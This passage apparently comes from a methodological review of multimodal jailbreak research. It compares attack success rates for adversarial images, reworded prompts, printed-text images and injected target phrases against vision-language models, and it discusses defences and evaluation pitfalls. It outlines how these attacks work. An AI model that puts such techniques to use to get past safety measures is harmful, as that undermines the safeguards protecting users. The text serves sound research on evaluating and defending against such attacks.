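UltraBreak combines its optimised image with a reworded request that asks the model to begin its answer in a particular way. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of the wording by removing the image. The table shows success rates on SafeBench. Its last row excludes Qwen2-VL, the model they optimised the image on.

| Model | No attack | New wording, no image | New wording and image |
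|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 18.4% | 15.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |
| Average of the last four models | 40.9% | 40.8% | 71.8% |

On average, the new wording made no difference and the image added 31 percentage points to the success rate. This is good evidence that the image contributes to transfer. But the wording had large effects on individual models, raising success by 28 points on Qwen-VL-Chat and lowering it by 38 on GLM-4.1V. On LLaVA-1.6, the attack did slightly better without the image.

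The measured gain on GLM-4.1V depends heavily on the baseline. The adversarial image seems to add 58 points when the full attack is compared with the new wording alone, but the full attack adds only 20 points over the original request. Testing the image with the original wording would show whether it helps by itself or mainly offsets the drop caused by the new wording. Testing a blank image with the new wording would separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of including any image.

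The wording of a prompt can affect the success rate more than the image does. In *MMJailBench*, the most and least effective of six wordings differed by more than 40 points, while the most effective type of image added 13 points over no image. When a study changes both at once, it is easy to mistake an effect of the text for an effect of the image.

### Why did an older attack do worse than no attack?

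Qi and colleagues' image barely worked when Cui and colleagues optimised it directly on Qwen2-VL. On SafeBench, it did worse than no attack, succeeding on 3 of 315 requests (0.95%) instead of 58 (18.4%), a drop far too large to be chance. On MM-SafetyBench, the success rate fell from 26.2% to 5.4%.

Qwen2-VL is clearly vulnerable to optimised images, which weakens one possible explanation, that newer models resist such attacks. UMK, whose search starts from the same kind of image, succeeded on almost every SafeBench request on Qwen2-VL, and Rahmatullaev and colleagues also jailbroke that model with a single universal image. Resistance would also explain a rate close to the baseline better than one far below it, unless the image made the model refuse more.

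A more convincing explanation is that the method doesn't fit the test. Qi and colleagues optimised for hateful text with no request present, whereas most SafeBench prompts ask for help with something, and the judge counts a reply as a success only if it gives that help. A hateful rant would score well on a toxicity test but fail on SafeBench, like the second reply in the bakery example.

The image may also have spoiled answers that Qwen2-VL would otherwise have given. Wang, Ji and colleagues had already found that this kind of image makes MiniGPT-4 worse at following instructions, and results on other models offer some support for this explanation. The image made on Qwen2-VL raised success from 14.3% to 28.9% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 46.0% to 67.6% on GLM-4.1V. Its average over five other models was 41.5%, almost the same as with no attack. Success collapsed almost completely only on Qwen2-VL,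 which suggests that the search did control that model's output, but steered it away from answering the request.

Broken answers therefore seem a more likely explanation than stronger refusals, but the success rate alone can't confirm this because refusals, rants and nonsense all count as failures. Sorting the failed replies into these groups would distinguish the two explanations.

UMK had a similar problem on models it wasn't optimised for. Its average success rate on SafeBench was 20.0%, half the rate without an attack. Its nearly meaningless suffix may have confused those models.

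### Disrupting an answer and injecting one

An attack can change a reply without producing what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao designed VisInject, the faint-perturbation experiment described earlier, to measure these two outcomes separately. They used seven target phrases, such as a web address or a request for a card number, and groups of two, three and four open VLMs. They added perturbations with a budget of 16/255 to three photographs and four screenshots.

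For every altered picture, they asked each model in the group 15 harmless questions and compared the replies with those for the original picture. This gave

7 phrases × 7 pictures × (2 + 3 + 4) models × 15 questions = 6,615 comparisons

The measured effect depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Wording of the reply changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| Reply changed substantially, according to a language-model judge | 46.6% |
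| Reply contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.76% |
| Reply contained the target phrase | 0.03% |

The third row includes fairly loose matches. In one, the target was a request for the user's card number, and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. Of the 50 replies in that row, 31 contained only a fragment on the same theme as the target.

Liu and Lao argue that the success rates of 60 to 80% reported for universal attacks count disruption as injection. Their results show how large this error could be, but the criticism doesn't apply to every attack they have in mind. Rahmatullaev and colleagues, for example, counted unsafe replies rather than changed ones. The low injection rate Liu and Lao found is also partly due to the indirect method, since Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised pictures directly at the same budget and forced exact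 replies to most unrelated questions.

Random noise of the same strength might also change the wording of some replies, so a noise baseline would make the 66.4% disruption figure easier to interpret. Liu and Lao also checked their judge against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they describe as a "human labeller".

### Testing every attack the same way

Different papers use different requests, models and judges, so Weng and colleagues built MMJ-Bench to run six attacks and four defences under one procedure. HADES had the highest success rate when GPT-4 was the judge, but attacks that used only an optimised image had higher rates than HADES when HarmBench's classifier was the judge.

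No attack was best on every model. With GPT-4 as judge, FigStep, which prints the request inside a picture, succeeded 85.5% of the time on Qwen-VL and 19.5% on the smaller version of MiniGPT-4. The optimised image imgJP succeeded 8.0% of the time on Qwen-VL and 62.5% on the smaller MiniGPT-4. Weng and colleagues suggest that models with better vision are more vulnerable to pictures containing readable text. But they optimised imgJP on versions of MiniGPT and only transferred it to Qwen-VL, so the attack didn't have equal access to both models, even though the procedure was shared.

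A low rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the attack. InstructBLIP often just repeated FigStep's printed text, and MiniGPT-4 sometimes apologised for being unable to generate images. *MMJailBench* corrects for this by leaving misunderstood inputs out of the total:

conditional ASR = successes / (attempts − misunderstood inputs)

For instructions printed in an image, the correction raised the success rate from 40.6% to 42.3%. Typed instructions succeeded 50.9% of the time by the same measure, so misreading explains little of the gap between printed and typed instructions on these newer models.

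Weng and colleagues also measured how useful each defended model remained. This matters because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. JailGuard, which detects attacks by altering the input and comparing the model's replies, cut imgJP's success rate on the smaller MiniGPT-4 from 51% to 18%, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.23 to 0.04. VLGuard, which trains a model on examples of safe behaviour with images, stopped every tested attack on two versions of LLaVA without lowering their scores. On Qwen-VL, it only reduced FigStep's success rate from 42% to 33%. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

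Jia and colleagues later extended this kind of testing to 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models, including eight closed ones.

### What to check before comparing two rates

The number of attempts can matter more than the method. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its own text jailbreak and 31% for GCG. The first figure allowed 392 replies per request and the second allowed one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success and the chances are independent, at least one of 392 will succeed

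1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

of the time. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests, with no jailbreak at all.

Before concluding that one attack is stronger or one model safer, a reader should therefore check:

- whether both rates use the same requests, and whether answering those requests would really be harmful
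- how many images, wordings and replies the attacker could try for each request
- what the rates are with no attack, with an ordinary image, and with the attack's wording but not its image
- whether the attacker optimised on the tested model or transferred the attack from another
- what the judge counts as success, and how often it agrees with people on replies from each attack and each model
- whether the failures are refusals, misunderstandings or broken answers
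- how many requests the test included, since with 100 requests a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 40 to 60%
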